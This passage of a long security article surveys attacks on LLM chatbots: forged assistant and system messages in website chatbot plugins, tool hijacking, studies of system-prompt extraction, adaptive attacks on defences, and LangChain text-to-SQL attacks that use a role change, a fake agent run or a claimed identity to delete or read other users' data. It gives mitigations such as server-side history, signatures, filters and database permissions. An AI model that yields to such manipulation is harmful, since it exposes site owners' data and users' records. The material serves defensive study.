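| Prompt extraction | System | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| | Assistant | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| | User | 2.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Task hijacking | System | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| | Assistant | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| | User | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool hijacking | System | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| | Assistant | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
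| | User | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The figures for the system label cover only the five OpenAI models, because Anthropic's and Google's accept a single system message at the start of a conversation. They shouldn't be compared directly with the figures for the other labels, which cover all 11. (The paper's text also puts task hijacking under the user label at about 20% with the lax prompt, twice the average in its own table.)

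For prompt extraction and task hijacking under the hardened prompt, the attacker's instructions never worked when sent as user text, but they worked in roughly four to six runs out of ten when sent with a forged label. Forging the label therefore cancels much of the benefit of a well-written system prompt.

Banning programming reduced task hijacking further, even with forged labels. The ban presumably does less to stop someone who wants a free translation, because the hardened prompt forbids that only in general terms.

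The zeros under the user label don't mean these chatbots were safe from typed attacks. For each goal, the researchers wrote a draft, had ChatGPT produce five variants and kept the one that did best in trials on some of the models. They were measuring the effect of the label and did not try to find the strongest attack. A patient attacker who writes his own variants could well do better.

The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may give quite different rates. But the flaw in the plugins doesn't depend on the model, because a server that accepts forged messages will pass them on to any model the owner switches to.

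### Why a stricter system prompt did not protect the tool

The water-bottle chatbot had instructions to post a notice in a Slack notifications channel whenever a customer mentioned the brand or a purchase. The attacker wanted it to post in the channel the whole company reads, with a link of his choosing in place of the topic. Employees might click the link because the notice came from their own chatbot.

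Hardening the system prompt did nothing to stop this. With forged system messages, the average rose from 3.0 to 6.0, but the increase came from only two of the five OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while the figure for GPT-4.1 mini fell. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that hardening makes tools less safe.

A likely reason is that posting notices is part of the chatbot's job. A rule against unrelated tasks doesn't cover posting the wrong text to the wrong channel. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the system prompt is largely separate from that of the tool instructions.

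Tool hijacking results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. All three Gemini models posted the attacker's notice in almost every run, even when he only typed into the chat box, so forging a label added almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 posted the notice in none of 30 runs when the instructions came as user text, but in all 30 when they came as a forged assistant message. An owner who tested Sonnet 4 only by typing into the chat box would have concluded that the tool was safe.

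The researchers then had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions to add rules, such as using only the channel and topics already configured. This cut successful attacks by 40–75%. The conference reviewers noted that it remains unclear how secure the defence is against attackers who adapt to it. For this tool, the plugin's code could enforce the channel rule by refusing to post to any other channel, whatever the model writes.

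### What the application sends back

An attacker has to know that a tool exists before misusing it. On sites with the most popular plugin, the page's code listed the active tools. During a chat, the network traffic also contained the arguments the model passed to each tool and the raw results. None of this appears in the chat window, but the browser's developer tools display it.

Kaya and colleagues used this leak to count tools without triggering any. In April 2025, two months after the plugin began to support tools, they found 144 chatbots with at least one. The most common ready-made tools were web search, on 43 chatbots, and appointment booking, on 40. Another 42 chatbots had tools that the site's developers had defined, and the leaked descriptions suggested functions such as database access, order lookup and password recovery. The researchers didn't test these because a test could have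 changed something on a real site.

If the job site returned its tool traffic as this plugin did, an attacker could ask an ordinary question about salaries and read, in his own browser, the SQL query and every row it fetched. The query would include the table names, so he wouldn't have to get them from the chatbot.

Four other plugins displayed the owner's system prompt in plain text, so an attacker there had no need to extract it.

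### Three ways to stop the forging

The most thorough remedy is to keep the history on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and an identifier, and the server looks up the rest. Microsoft reports that Copilot and ChatGPT work like this and are not susceptible to its attack. According to Microsoft, most providers leave the history with the client because a service is easier to scale if its servers don't store anything between requests.

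"Client" has two meanings here. The model provider's client is usually the website's server, while the website's client is the visitor's browser. The server can properly supply the history to the provider, but it is a problem if the server accepts that history from the browser.

A chat history stored on the server is only as safe as the database that holds it. Foojay's *how chat memory manipulation can ruin your ai system* demonstrates this on a booking site. The attack needs a second, conventional flaw, which here is SQL injection through the site's search field. The attacker uses it to insert an invented conversation into the stored messages, ending with the chatbot's confirmation that it has deleted a booking. He then asks the chatbot to confirm, and the model calls the function that actually deletes the booking, against the site's policy.

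The alternative is to let the browser keep the history but have the server sign it. Suppose the server holds a secret key $k$, the conversation has the identifier $c$, and its messages so far are $m_1, \dots, m_t$, each including its role. With every reply, the server sends a code

$$\tau_t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c, m_1, \dots, m_t)$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without the key. When the history comes back, the server calculates the code again and rejects the request if the two differ. Changing a word, a role or the order of messages would give the attacker away. He can still send back an earlier version of the history with its matching code, for example to get rid of a refusal, but he could achieve much the same by starting a new chat.

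Signature checks have to cover the whole conversation history. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes how the train operator's chatbot sent the full conversation with every question and attached signatures to messages that had passed a content check, but the server verified only the latest message's signature. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners sent a harmless latest message, rewrote the earlier ones and got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. The server also accepted arbitrary text as conversation and message identifiers, although Donald did not test whether this gave access to other people's chats.

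The third remedy is for the server to assign roles itself and ignore any labels the browser sends. Rejecting only forged system messages would achieve little, since forged assistant messages worked almost as often on the live sites. The server has to treat everything from the browser as user text, so in practice it also needs a stored or signed history as a trustworthy record of what the model said earlier.

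None of the three prevents a visitor from typing a fake transcript into their one permitted message. Research on role confusion found that models sometimes go by a text's style instead of its label, so this may occasionally work. The results for the user label are a rough guide to the remaining risk. They show hardly any prompt extraction or task hijacking under a hardened prompt, but a good deal of tool hijacking on some models.

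### What the vendors did

Kaya and colleagues reported the forging flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the makers of the most popular plugin had moved the history to their own servers and introduced stricter system prompts that banned programming. The default tool instructions they later supplied were still easy to override. The leak of tool traffic also came after this fix, so the makers were still sending the browser more than it needed, even though they no longer trusted what it sent them.

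The makers of the second most popular plugin only added a log warning, explaining that some customers' set-ups "rely on the ability to modify messages". Another plugin's makers quickly stopped exposing system prompts, and the makers of the plugin that exposed OpenAI keys partly fixed that problem. Neither group had fixed the forging flaw when the paper appeared in November 2025. The makers of the remaining four plugins had not replied or had taken no action.

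Meanwhile, the seven plugins without a fix had spread from about 3,800 sites in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl to about 5,700 in the April 2025 edition. The most popular plugin had grown even faster, to 7,600 sites, so its fix protected more chatbots than all the others put together.

Eurostar's response was slower and harder to follow. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Pen Test Partners first wrote to the company in mid-June and heard nothing. When Pen Test Partners followed up on LinkedIn, a Eurostar security executive suggested the firm's persistence might count as blackmail. Eurostar later admitted it had overlooked the original email. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before going public, but quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue".

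### Whether a forged history is a vulnerability

A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argues in *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of Donald's findings weren't vulnerabilities. Donald hadn't reached anyone else's data or taken an unauthorized action. Evading the content check only let him steer the model with different text, and anyone can steer a language model with text. The system prompt wasn't much of a secret, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. On this view, trusting the chat history the browser sends matters only if the model can take privileged actions or access sensitive data.

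This seems right for Eurostar's chatbot as Donald found it. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that the company had not connected the chatbot to its customer database. Donald thought the greater risk lay in what such a chatbot might be allowed to do later.

An owner can connect a tool to a chatbot in an afternoon, long after anyone last checked how the plugin handles conversation history. In mid-2024, most of the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied could only produce text. Less than a year later, more than a hundred chatbots using the same plugin could also call other software. Even a chatbot without tools can cost its owner money if strangers use it to write code.

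The job site already meets the condition, because its chatbot can read and change every table. A forged history would make it easier to get the model to write a harmful query, but it wouldn't change which queries the database accepts. Verifying the history there is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace restricting the chatbot's database account.

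## What the attacker knows, can find out and can retry

Before his first message, the attacker on the job site knows only what the public pages show, how such sites usually operate, and what the software's makers have published. He can often get the rest from the chatbot, as the attacker in Pedro and colleagues' study gets the database schema.

| Item | What he may know beforehand | How he can learn more by asking | What he gains |
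|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Public templates for similar chatbots | Ask the model to repeat, translate or summarise its instructions | The rules, their exceptions and often the tools |
| Tools | That a chatbot with live data must have some | Ask what it can do, or read a leaked prompt | A list of actions worth requesting |
| Database schema | Likely names, such as "users" | Ask what the chatbot can look up, or extract the template | The ability to steer the model to a particular table |
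| Model identity | The model's name, if the site advertises it | Ask the model | A chance to practise on the same model elsewhere |

The chatbot's answers about itself aren't always right. It may invent a table name, for instance, but the attacker can check by asking a question that it could answer only if a table of that name existed. Checking which model is behind the chatbot is harder. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of those 11 never named the right one, however the researchers asked.

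### Why defenders assume that the attacker knows the design

One of Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 requirements for military ciphers was that the system should not have to be secret, and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Security engineers have since generalised this into Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows everything about a design except a key. They assume this because many people see a design and replacing it takes a long time, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it in minutes.

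A system prompt is much more like a design than a key. It often follows a public template, several people have usually read it, and the application passes it to a model that replies to strangers. If it leaks, the developer can replace it, but the same model may leak the new one too. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) mentions public collections that hold the prompts of more than 30 AI products, and cites OWASP's advice not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security.

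A design that depends on a secret prompt fails when reading the prompt lets the attacker do something he couldn't do before. A password in the prompt is the obvious case, but exceptions to rules are easier to overlook. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in detail once the user has established an educational purpose. Anyone who has read that rule can claim such a purpose. On the job site, a prompt might tell the model to reveal phone numbers only to people who type a staff code. That rule no longer protects the numbers once the prompt leaks, but a login check in the server code works just as well if everyone knows about it.

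Keeping a prompt private still slows the attacker down, so there is no need to publish it. The principle is only that a defence shouldn't rely on that delay. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which sets out a test protocol for defences that work outside the model, accordingly gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy. A defence that withstands this attacker will also withstand one who has to guess, but the reverse doesn't hold.

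### Four studies of leaked prompts

Four studies from 2026 measured how easily system prompts leak. Yang et al. attacked public applications. Zheng et al. and Serpa et al. queried models directly through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies. Nayan et al. measured how much still leaked when their monitor, AdvGuard, was placed in front of the model.

Researchers who extract text from somebody else's application usually can't compare it with the original, so the studies differ most in what they count as a leak.

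| Study | Target | Attempts | Evidence of a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, January | 41 models | Up to 20 per model | Different attempts produce similar text | All 41 leaked |
| Yang and colleagues, June | 1,200 applications on six platforms | Each query ten times | The developer confirms it, or seven of ten replies agree and two reviewers accept them | 81.0–93.5% leaked, depending on the platform |
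| Nayan and colleagues, October | Four small open models | Two automated attacks that adapt to replies | Comparison with the known prompt | Exact-match score of at most 0.01, against 0.73–0.95 without a defence |
| Serpa and colleagues, November | 363 models | No fixed limit | The reply contains a planted code | 296 leaked, 50 did not, 17 could not be tested |

### What public applications gave away

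Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each platform with queries that security communities had already published, so the attack didn't require devising new ones. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked. When the researchers couldn't reach a developer to confirm a leak, they relied on the model giving consistent answers. This rules out instructions that the model made up only once, but a model could also make up the same plausible instructions repeatedly.

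All the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked, in enough detail for someone to copy it. About 5% revealed workflow details such as how the application called its tools, and nearly as many revealed private documents. Access secrets such as keys and private addresses appeared in 1.6%, which would be about 17 applications. The platform's rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection appeared in 0.8%, and would help an attacker plan his next attempt.

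About 52% of the leaked prompts included an instruction to keep them confidential. This shows that such instructions often fail, but not how often they succeed, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts that didn't leak.

In controlled tests, Zheng and colleagues wrote their own prompts for four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how closely the extracted text matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.719 without any defence, 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 with a long description of known attack methods. With Opus 4.5, the simple instruction seemed to make the result slightly worse. Two texts on the same subject can score well above zero without either copying the other, so these scores aren't percentages of the text recovered.

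Yang and colleagues looked for a cause inside three small open models. When a model writes a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, known as attention, that determines how much that word influences the next one. The researchers compared the average attention on the confidentiality instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, with that on the attacker's query, $A_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

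This ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, from the first word of the reply onward. The query's words had slightly higher raw scores than the instruction's, probably because they were closer to what the model was about to write. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them, which makes small differences large.

This alone is only a correlation. But Yang and colleagues built a defence to shift attention back to the instruction, and it also reduced leakage, which suggests that attention is at least part of the cause. It is less clear whether the same happens in much larger models.

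### When answers agree but may be wrong

Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent choose between 28 methods of extraction, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. To decide what to try next, the agent gave each method $s$ the score

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the method's success rate so far, $n_s$ is how often the agent has used it, $N$ is the number of attempts with all methods, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for rarely used methods, which keeps the agent from settling too early on the first one that works.

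The agent counted an extraction as successful if its attempts were at least 0.7 similar to one another on average. Extraction succeeded on all 41 models, about 85% of them at the first attempt. Where the researchers could obtain the real text, comparisons with it supported the method. xAI has published Grok's prompt, and the extracted version scored 0.89 against it.

Even so, "all 41 leaked" probably claims too much. The researchers classed 68% of the results as weak, meaning they contained basic identity details and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. People who call a model through a service like OpenRouter normally supply their own system prompt, so many of these models may have had little hidden text to reveal and may have described how their makers trained them instead. The 11 models that misnamed their developer also passed the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge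 that for these models the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

### A planted code that is easy to check

In a study they call Nevan, Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by planting the secret themselves. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to obtain the code. Only an exact copy counted, which ruled out false successes, but the test would miss a code that the model revealed in altered form.

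Simple methods were enough for most models. Asking for a French translation of the instructions worked on 116 models, and asking for a rewrite in plainer English worked on another 67. The researchers removed a model from the list as soon as it leaked, so these numbers depend on the order of the attempts and don't show that French works better than English. Including four models released later, there were 300 captures, and in at least 272 the successful conversation contained only one user message.

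The 50 models that kept the code secret include many of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from earlier in 2026, revealed it. The researcher and the agent then concentrated on the most resistant models. Their records list about 2,700 further conversations, one of which succeeded in getting the code. This is good evidence that recent models have improved at this task, though Serpa and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the models would resist methods nobody tried.

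A random code is also unusually easy to protect, because an honest user never needs it. The table names in the job site's prompt are harder to protect, since the chatbot uses them routinely and may well mention them when a user asks what it can look up.

### One attempt, twenty or three hundred

Suppose that a certain kind of message gets a harmful query out of the job site's chatbot once in every hundred attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

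$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker limited to a single prompt, as in the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, succeeds with probability 1%. The probability rises to 18% with the 20 attempts that Zheng and colleagues allowed, to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, with 100 attempts, and to 95% with 300. It approaches 100% under the unrestricted access that Yang and colleagues assume.

A defender can also start from an acceptable overall risk and calculate the per-attempt success rate it allows. To keep the attacker's chance of at least one success in 300 attempts below 1%, that rate must be below about 1 in 30,000. A test with a few hundred prompts can't distinguish that rate from 1 in 1,000, which would give the attacker about a 26% chance.

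The calculation only works if $p$ is the chance that a repeated attempt succeeds against the same target, and published percentages often measure something else. When Kaya and colleagues asked live chatbots directly for their instructions, 1% of the chatbots complied. If those chatbots would always comply and the others never would, asking the others 300 times would achieve nothing. If instead each attempt succeeds 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per target would succeed against only 43% of targets, rather than the 63% expected if every target had a 1% success rate. The 2,700 conversations in the Nevan study also illustrate that $p$ may be close to zero for every method an attacker has thought of.

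Repeating the same message may also add little because some applications set the model's randomness so low that it gives nearly the same answer each time. In Zheng and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4, the best prompt obtained with a plain request scored 0.80 after three attempts and after ten. When the agent chose between methods, the best score rose from 0.76 after three attempts to 0.89 after ten.

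### Attempts within one conversation

Attempts in the same conversation aren't independent, because the application sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. A model that has refused once may keep refusing, but it may also go along with a bigger request after agreeing to several small ones. Serpa and colleagues captured one code this way over five messages, and Zheng and colleagues needed 11 turns for a version of GPT-5.2.

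The formula can allow for this. Let $p_i$ be the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds given that all the previous ones failed. Then

$$P_n = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and every refusal halves the chance of the next, an attacker with unlimited attempts has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. If the attacker learns something from each failure, the chance may instead rise with each attempt.

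An attacker can continue a conversation that is going well and open a new one after a firm refusal. A limit on messages per conversation interrupts slow persuasion but doesn't stop the attacker from starting a new conversation. An attacker who can forge the conversation history can remove the refusal without starting over.

The attacker can remember what he learned in earlier conversations when he starts a new one, even though the model can't. For example, he can use a table name he learned in one conversation in the next. A test that resets the attacker's knowledge along with the chat will therefore underestimate what he can do.

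### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers have often tested defences with a fixed list of attacks, which shows how a defence copes with messages written before it existed. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, criticised this practice and the use of weak automated searches. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

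*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the methods the attackers used: searches guided by the model's gradients, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from the attacks that worked), random search, and manual exploration by people. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives their success rate as above 90%, a second-hand figure best treated as approximate. Such rates also usually count searches that eventually found a working attack, and a single message is much less likely to succeed.

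Only one of the four methods, gradient-based search, needs access to a model's internals. An attacker who sees only replies can use the other three if the application allows enough attempts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes the failures to attackers who know either the gradients or the defence's decision boundary, the line between what it lets through and what it blocks. An attacker can map that boundary by sending slightly different messages and noting which ones get an answer. Refusals that explain which rule a message broke make this easier.

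Later studies have mostly supported Nasr and colleagues but found smaller effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

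Newer models resist more attacks, but their resistance still falls as the number of attempts grows. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker against a range of models. The most robust defender, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. More capable attacking models also succeeded more often, so testing with last year's attacker may overstate how well a defence works.

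*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one defence that held. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. It eventually broke every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself. In 15,000 attacks, however, it got no secrets past a filter in the application's code that checked each reply before sending it. If those attacks were independent and typical, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 5,000, but that is far below 1%.

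A similar filter did worse when Nayan and colleagues used one to protect whole system prompts. It removed leaked text from the replies, but in 9–33% of cases the attackers still recovered text that contained the whole prompt word for word. This is probably because code can recognise a short, fixed secret more easily than a long passage that the model may split up or rephrase.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injected instructions, describes a trial against an automated attacker that learns from rewards. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had no success to learn from. The researchers declined to report this as evidence of robustness, which seems right, since a better attacker might have found a first success to learn from.

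### Rate limits and accounts

A rate limit caps how many messages someone can send in a given time. If the job site allowed 20 questions an hour, 300 attempts would take 15 hours. The limit slows the attack without lowering its eventual chance of success, unless somebody notices the attack in the meantime or the site also sets a cap that never resets. It also caps the bill for model calls and gives the owner time to read the logs and fix whatever the attacker has found.

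The server applies rate limits to something it can recognise, such as an account. With five accounts, an attacker can make the same 300 attempts in three hours. If anonymous visitors can use the chat, the server has only weaker identifiers, such as a cookie or a network address, and the attacker can change both. Requiring registration makes each extra identity harder to get, particularly if the site checks that an employer exists.

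The attacker may also need fewer attempts on the live site than the formula predicts, because he can do much of the search for a working attack on a downloaded model, where the site's limits don't apply. In one part of the visual-injection benchmark, the attacker prepared pages against a different agent, without querying the target, and then reused them on the target.

### Detecting the attempts

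AdvGuard, the monitor that Nayan and colleagues built, first uses a small classifier to score each message for signs of an extraction attempt, and blocks messages with high scores. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold. An honest user's questions tend to stay separate or form small groups, while someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large, strongly linked group.

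AdvGuard adds up the similarities in each group and applies a statistical test for outliers. A large total could also come from a person revising an essay, so a neural network examines the pattern of links before AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

AdvGuard caught 91–100% of attack messages mixed in with ordinary questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It also did well against the two adaptive attacks, as measured by exact-match scores, but the protected models were small and included the 2019 model GPT-2.

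AdvGuard analyzes a group of messages only once the group contains 30. Before that, it depends on the classifier, which caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests but only 69% in another, where ordinary conversations surrounded them. Most of the captures in the Nevan study took a single message, so the group analysis would have come too late for them. More than half also involved a language other than English, while Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard only on English prompts. AdvGuard might still have caught many of those attempts, but nobody has tested it on them.

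False alarms would probably be a bigger nuisance on a real site than in these tests, where one message in ten was an attack. In ordinary conversations, AdvGuard wrongly flagged 1.3–3.4% of honest messages. If one message in a thousand is an attack, that is about 13 to 34 false alarms per attack message. Some of these would lock an honest user out of the session.

Detection limits the attacker most if it costs him his account. Suppose the site catches each attempt with probability $d$ before it reaches the model and closes the account when it does. The chance that he succeeds before losing the account, however many attempts he makes, is

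$$\frac{(1-d)\,p}{d + (1-d)\,p}$$

With $p$ at 1%, even a detector that catches one attempt in ten lowers the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about 8%. Opening ten accounts raises it to 58%. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading an attack over several identities makes it harder to combine what the attacker learns from each. That is true when the attacker must piece a prompt together from many replies, but not when a single message is enough, because it can come from any account.

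## From a typed question to a database command

On the job site, a single message was enough for each of the direct attacks that Pedro and colleagues describe. The attacker didn't tamper with a network request or work towards his goal over a long conversation. He typed into the chat box, and the database did what he wanted. (An outsider would first need a few questions to learn the table names.)

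The attacker's words become a command when LangChain extracts the query from the model's reply and sends it to PostgreSQL. LangChain doesn't check whether the query is related to the question, and PostgreSQL runs it because the chatbot's account has full rights.

### Why the attacker need not type any SQL

In ordinary SQL injection, a developer has written the query in advance and left a gap for the visitor's input, such as the name of a city. If the server pastes the input straight into the gap, an attacker can type a quotation mark that ends the city name early and then add their own SQL. Developers prevent this with prepared statements, which send the query and the input to the database separately. The input then can't change the structure of the query, so the database treats whatever the attacker types as the name of a city.

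The model behind the job site's chatbot writes a new query for each question instead of filling a gap in a fixed one. The attacker influences that query through the meaning of his message rather than its punctuation. If he asks in plain English to change the phone number on John Doe's account, the model writes a correct command to update the record. Because the command is well formed, Pedro and colleagues expect conventional tools for cleaning SQL input to miss it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider prepared statements necessary wherever an application inserts a visitor's values into a query, but insufficient when the model generates the query's structure.

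### When the prompt forbids nothing

For the 2023 preprint, Pedro and colleagues used version 0.0.189 of LangChain and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with the model's randomness set to zero. They ran each attack 30 times on both the one-query chatbot and the SQL agent.

The researchers started with LangChain's default template, which contains advice on writing good queries but no rules about which data is private or whether visitors may change it. In one attack, they typed an SQL command that deletes the users table, and the model copied it into the query field. In the other two, they asked in English for a change to another user's phone number and for the full contents of the users table. The model wrote the SQL itself, using the table and column names that LangChain had put in the prompt. All three attacks succeeded in every run on both versions of the chatbot.

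It is debatable whether these requests count as prompt injection, since the model hardly departed from its instructions. A company might want this behaviour from an internal tool for its database administrators. The model had no information about whether the user was an administrator or a stranger.

The 100% figure mainly shows that the result is repeatable, because it comes from 30 runs of one message with the model's randomness set to zero. Pedro and colleagues chose these examples from a larger number of attempts, so the figure isn't the share of all attacks that would work. The conference version reports the same rates from 20 runs each with a newer version of LangChain. Pedro and colleagues also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, a rival library whose code for turning questions into SQL is very similar.

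### A rule against changing data

A developer who noticed these problems might add a rule to the prompt. Pedro and colleagues told the model to write only SELECT statements, the SQL commands that read data, and to put the word REFUSE in the query field if anyone asked it to change the database. The rule stopped a simple attack. When they told the model to ignore its instructions and delete the users table, it wrote REFUSE.

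The attacker got past the rule with a longer message. He gave the model a new role without restrictions and claimed it had permission to delete tables for debugging. Below this, he wrote a fake run in LangChain's own format, with a query that deleted the table, an empty result and an answer confirming the deletion. He then began a new question that repeated his original instruction word for word.

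After LangChain inserted all this into its template, the prompt ended with a question, an apparently completed answer and the same question again. Everything was in one string, so nothing showed that the visitor had written the invented fields. The most natural continuation was to repeat the query, and the model did so in all 30 runs on both versions of the chatbot. The deletion in the invented answer had never happened, but LangChain sent the model's repeated query to the database.

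*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later magazine article for practitioners, attributes this to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. The method resembles the forged assistant messages that worked on chatbot plugins, but here the whole forgery fits into one typed message, so storing the conversation on the server wouldn't prevent it. The attacker needs to know LangChain's field names, but can look them up in a published template without seeing the site's own code.

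The experiment doesn't show how much the invented run contributed, because the message that failed also lacked the new role and the claim of permission. Pedro and colleagues give no success rate for a message with only those two elements. They say they added the invented run to improve the success rate, which suggests that simpler versions sometimes worked.

### A rule against reading other people's data

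For the next rule, which concerned privacy, Pedro and colleagues changed LangChain to add the logged-in user's ID number to the prompt, with instructions to return only that user's data and not to let the question change the ID.

The rule blocked a direct request. When user 1 asked for the email address of user 2, the model combined the request with the rule and wrote a query for a record whose user ID was both 2 and 1. No such record can exist, so the database returned nothing.

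The attacker then claimed to be user 2 and asked for user 2's email address. The model left out the condition that the record belong to user 1, so the restriction failed in every run. The attacker hadn't broken into user 2's account or learned the password.

The application could identify the user because user 1 had logged in. But it included this identity only as a sentence in the prompt, which the attacker could contradict with another sentence.

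Pedro and colleagues tried only fairly simple rules, and they acknowledge that longer prompts with examples of attacks might work better. They object to relying on prompts because they know of no way to write one that is provably secure against every input. Few defences meet that standard, but a developer who relies on a prompt also has no good way to estimate how far it falls short.

### The same attacks on seven models

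To find out whether GPT-3.5 was unusually vulnerable, Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and four openly available models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. They omitted the attacks on the default template, which they considered trivial on any model. Both prompt rules failed on all seven models when the chatbot ran one query per question. With the SQL agent, both rules failed on all five models tested. The researchers excluded Guanaco and Tulu from that test because these two models couldn't operate the agent reliably and, for example, called tools that didn't exist.

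GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and needed elaborate messages. These often confused the other models, so the researchers had to rewrite and simplify most of their prompts, although almost all the prompts written for GPT-3.5 worked on Vicuna. The comparison records only whether the researchers eventually found a message that worked, not how much more effort GPT-4 required or how often a first attempt would succeed.

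Separating message roles did not stop the attacks on Llama 2. The researchers followed its maker's recommended format, putting LangChain's instructions in a system section and the visitor's question outside it. Llama 2 predates OpenAI's work on training models to rank instructions by source, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the same separation would work today.

All seven models have been superseded, and the success rates shouldn't be applied to newer models. But the path from the model's reply to the database stays the same when the owner switches models.

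### Five applications from GitHub

A test site built for attacks may be easier to attack than real software, so for the conference version, Pedro and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use a language model to query a database. They selected five, mostly by popularity, and installed copies on their own machines for ethical reasons. They then hired two security analysts, who practised on the job site before each spending up to three hours on each application.

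| Application | Direct attack that changes data | What limited the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dataherald | Not possible | The code rejects queries that write to the database |
| Streamlit agent, SQL version | Worked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Only the prompt |
| Streamlit agent, MRKL version | Worked with both | Only the prompt |
| qabot | Worked with both | Only the prompt |
| Na2SQL | Worked with both | Nothing: its prompt has no rule against changes |

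The analysts found a working attack on all five applications, but on Dataherald they could only manipulate an answer, using text stored in the database. The few lines of code that reject write queries protected Dataherald's data from both direct and stored attacks. None of the applications had a rule about which user may read which records, so the analysts had none to bypass. An application like this may be safe for one person analysing their own data but unsuitable for a public website.

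Pedro and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write attacks. They trained it on 361 prompts that the analysts had tried on the job site, 75 of which had worked, along with rewritten versions. The model had up to 40 attempts at each combination of application, underlying model and attack. It succeeded in 11 of 23 combinations, while the analysts succeeded in 22. It succeeded in six of the eight combinations that used direct attacks. An attacker who can send 40 messages may therefore need little skill of their own, at least against models of that generation.

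The sample has only five applications, two of them from the same repository. All are open-source projects, which may be less carefully secured than a company's production system. In the magazine article, Pedro and colleagues say that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way remain rare, and suggest that limited disclosure is one reason. They also call GPT-4's greater resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation", since a determined attacker still got through.

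### Defences that do not rely on the prompt

The preprint and the conference version each propose four defences, three of which appear in both. The preprint's fourth is database permissions, which the conference version replaces with a filter that checks queries. Pedro and colleagues made this change because they wanted defences that could be built into LangChain, whereas a developer has to set permissions in the database. A site owner can use both the permissions and the filter.

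| Defence | Stopped the direct attacks that change data | Stopped the direct attacks that read other users' data | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | Yes | No | Negligible |
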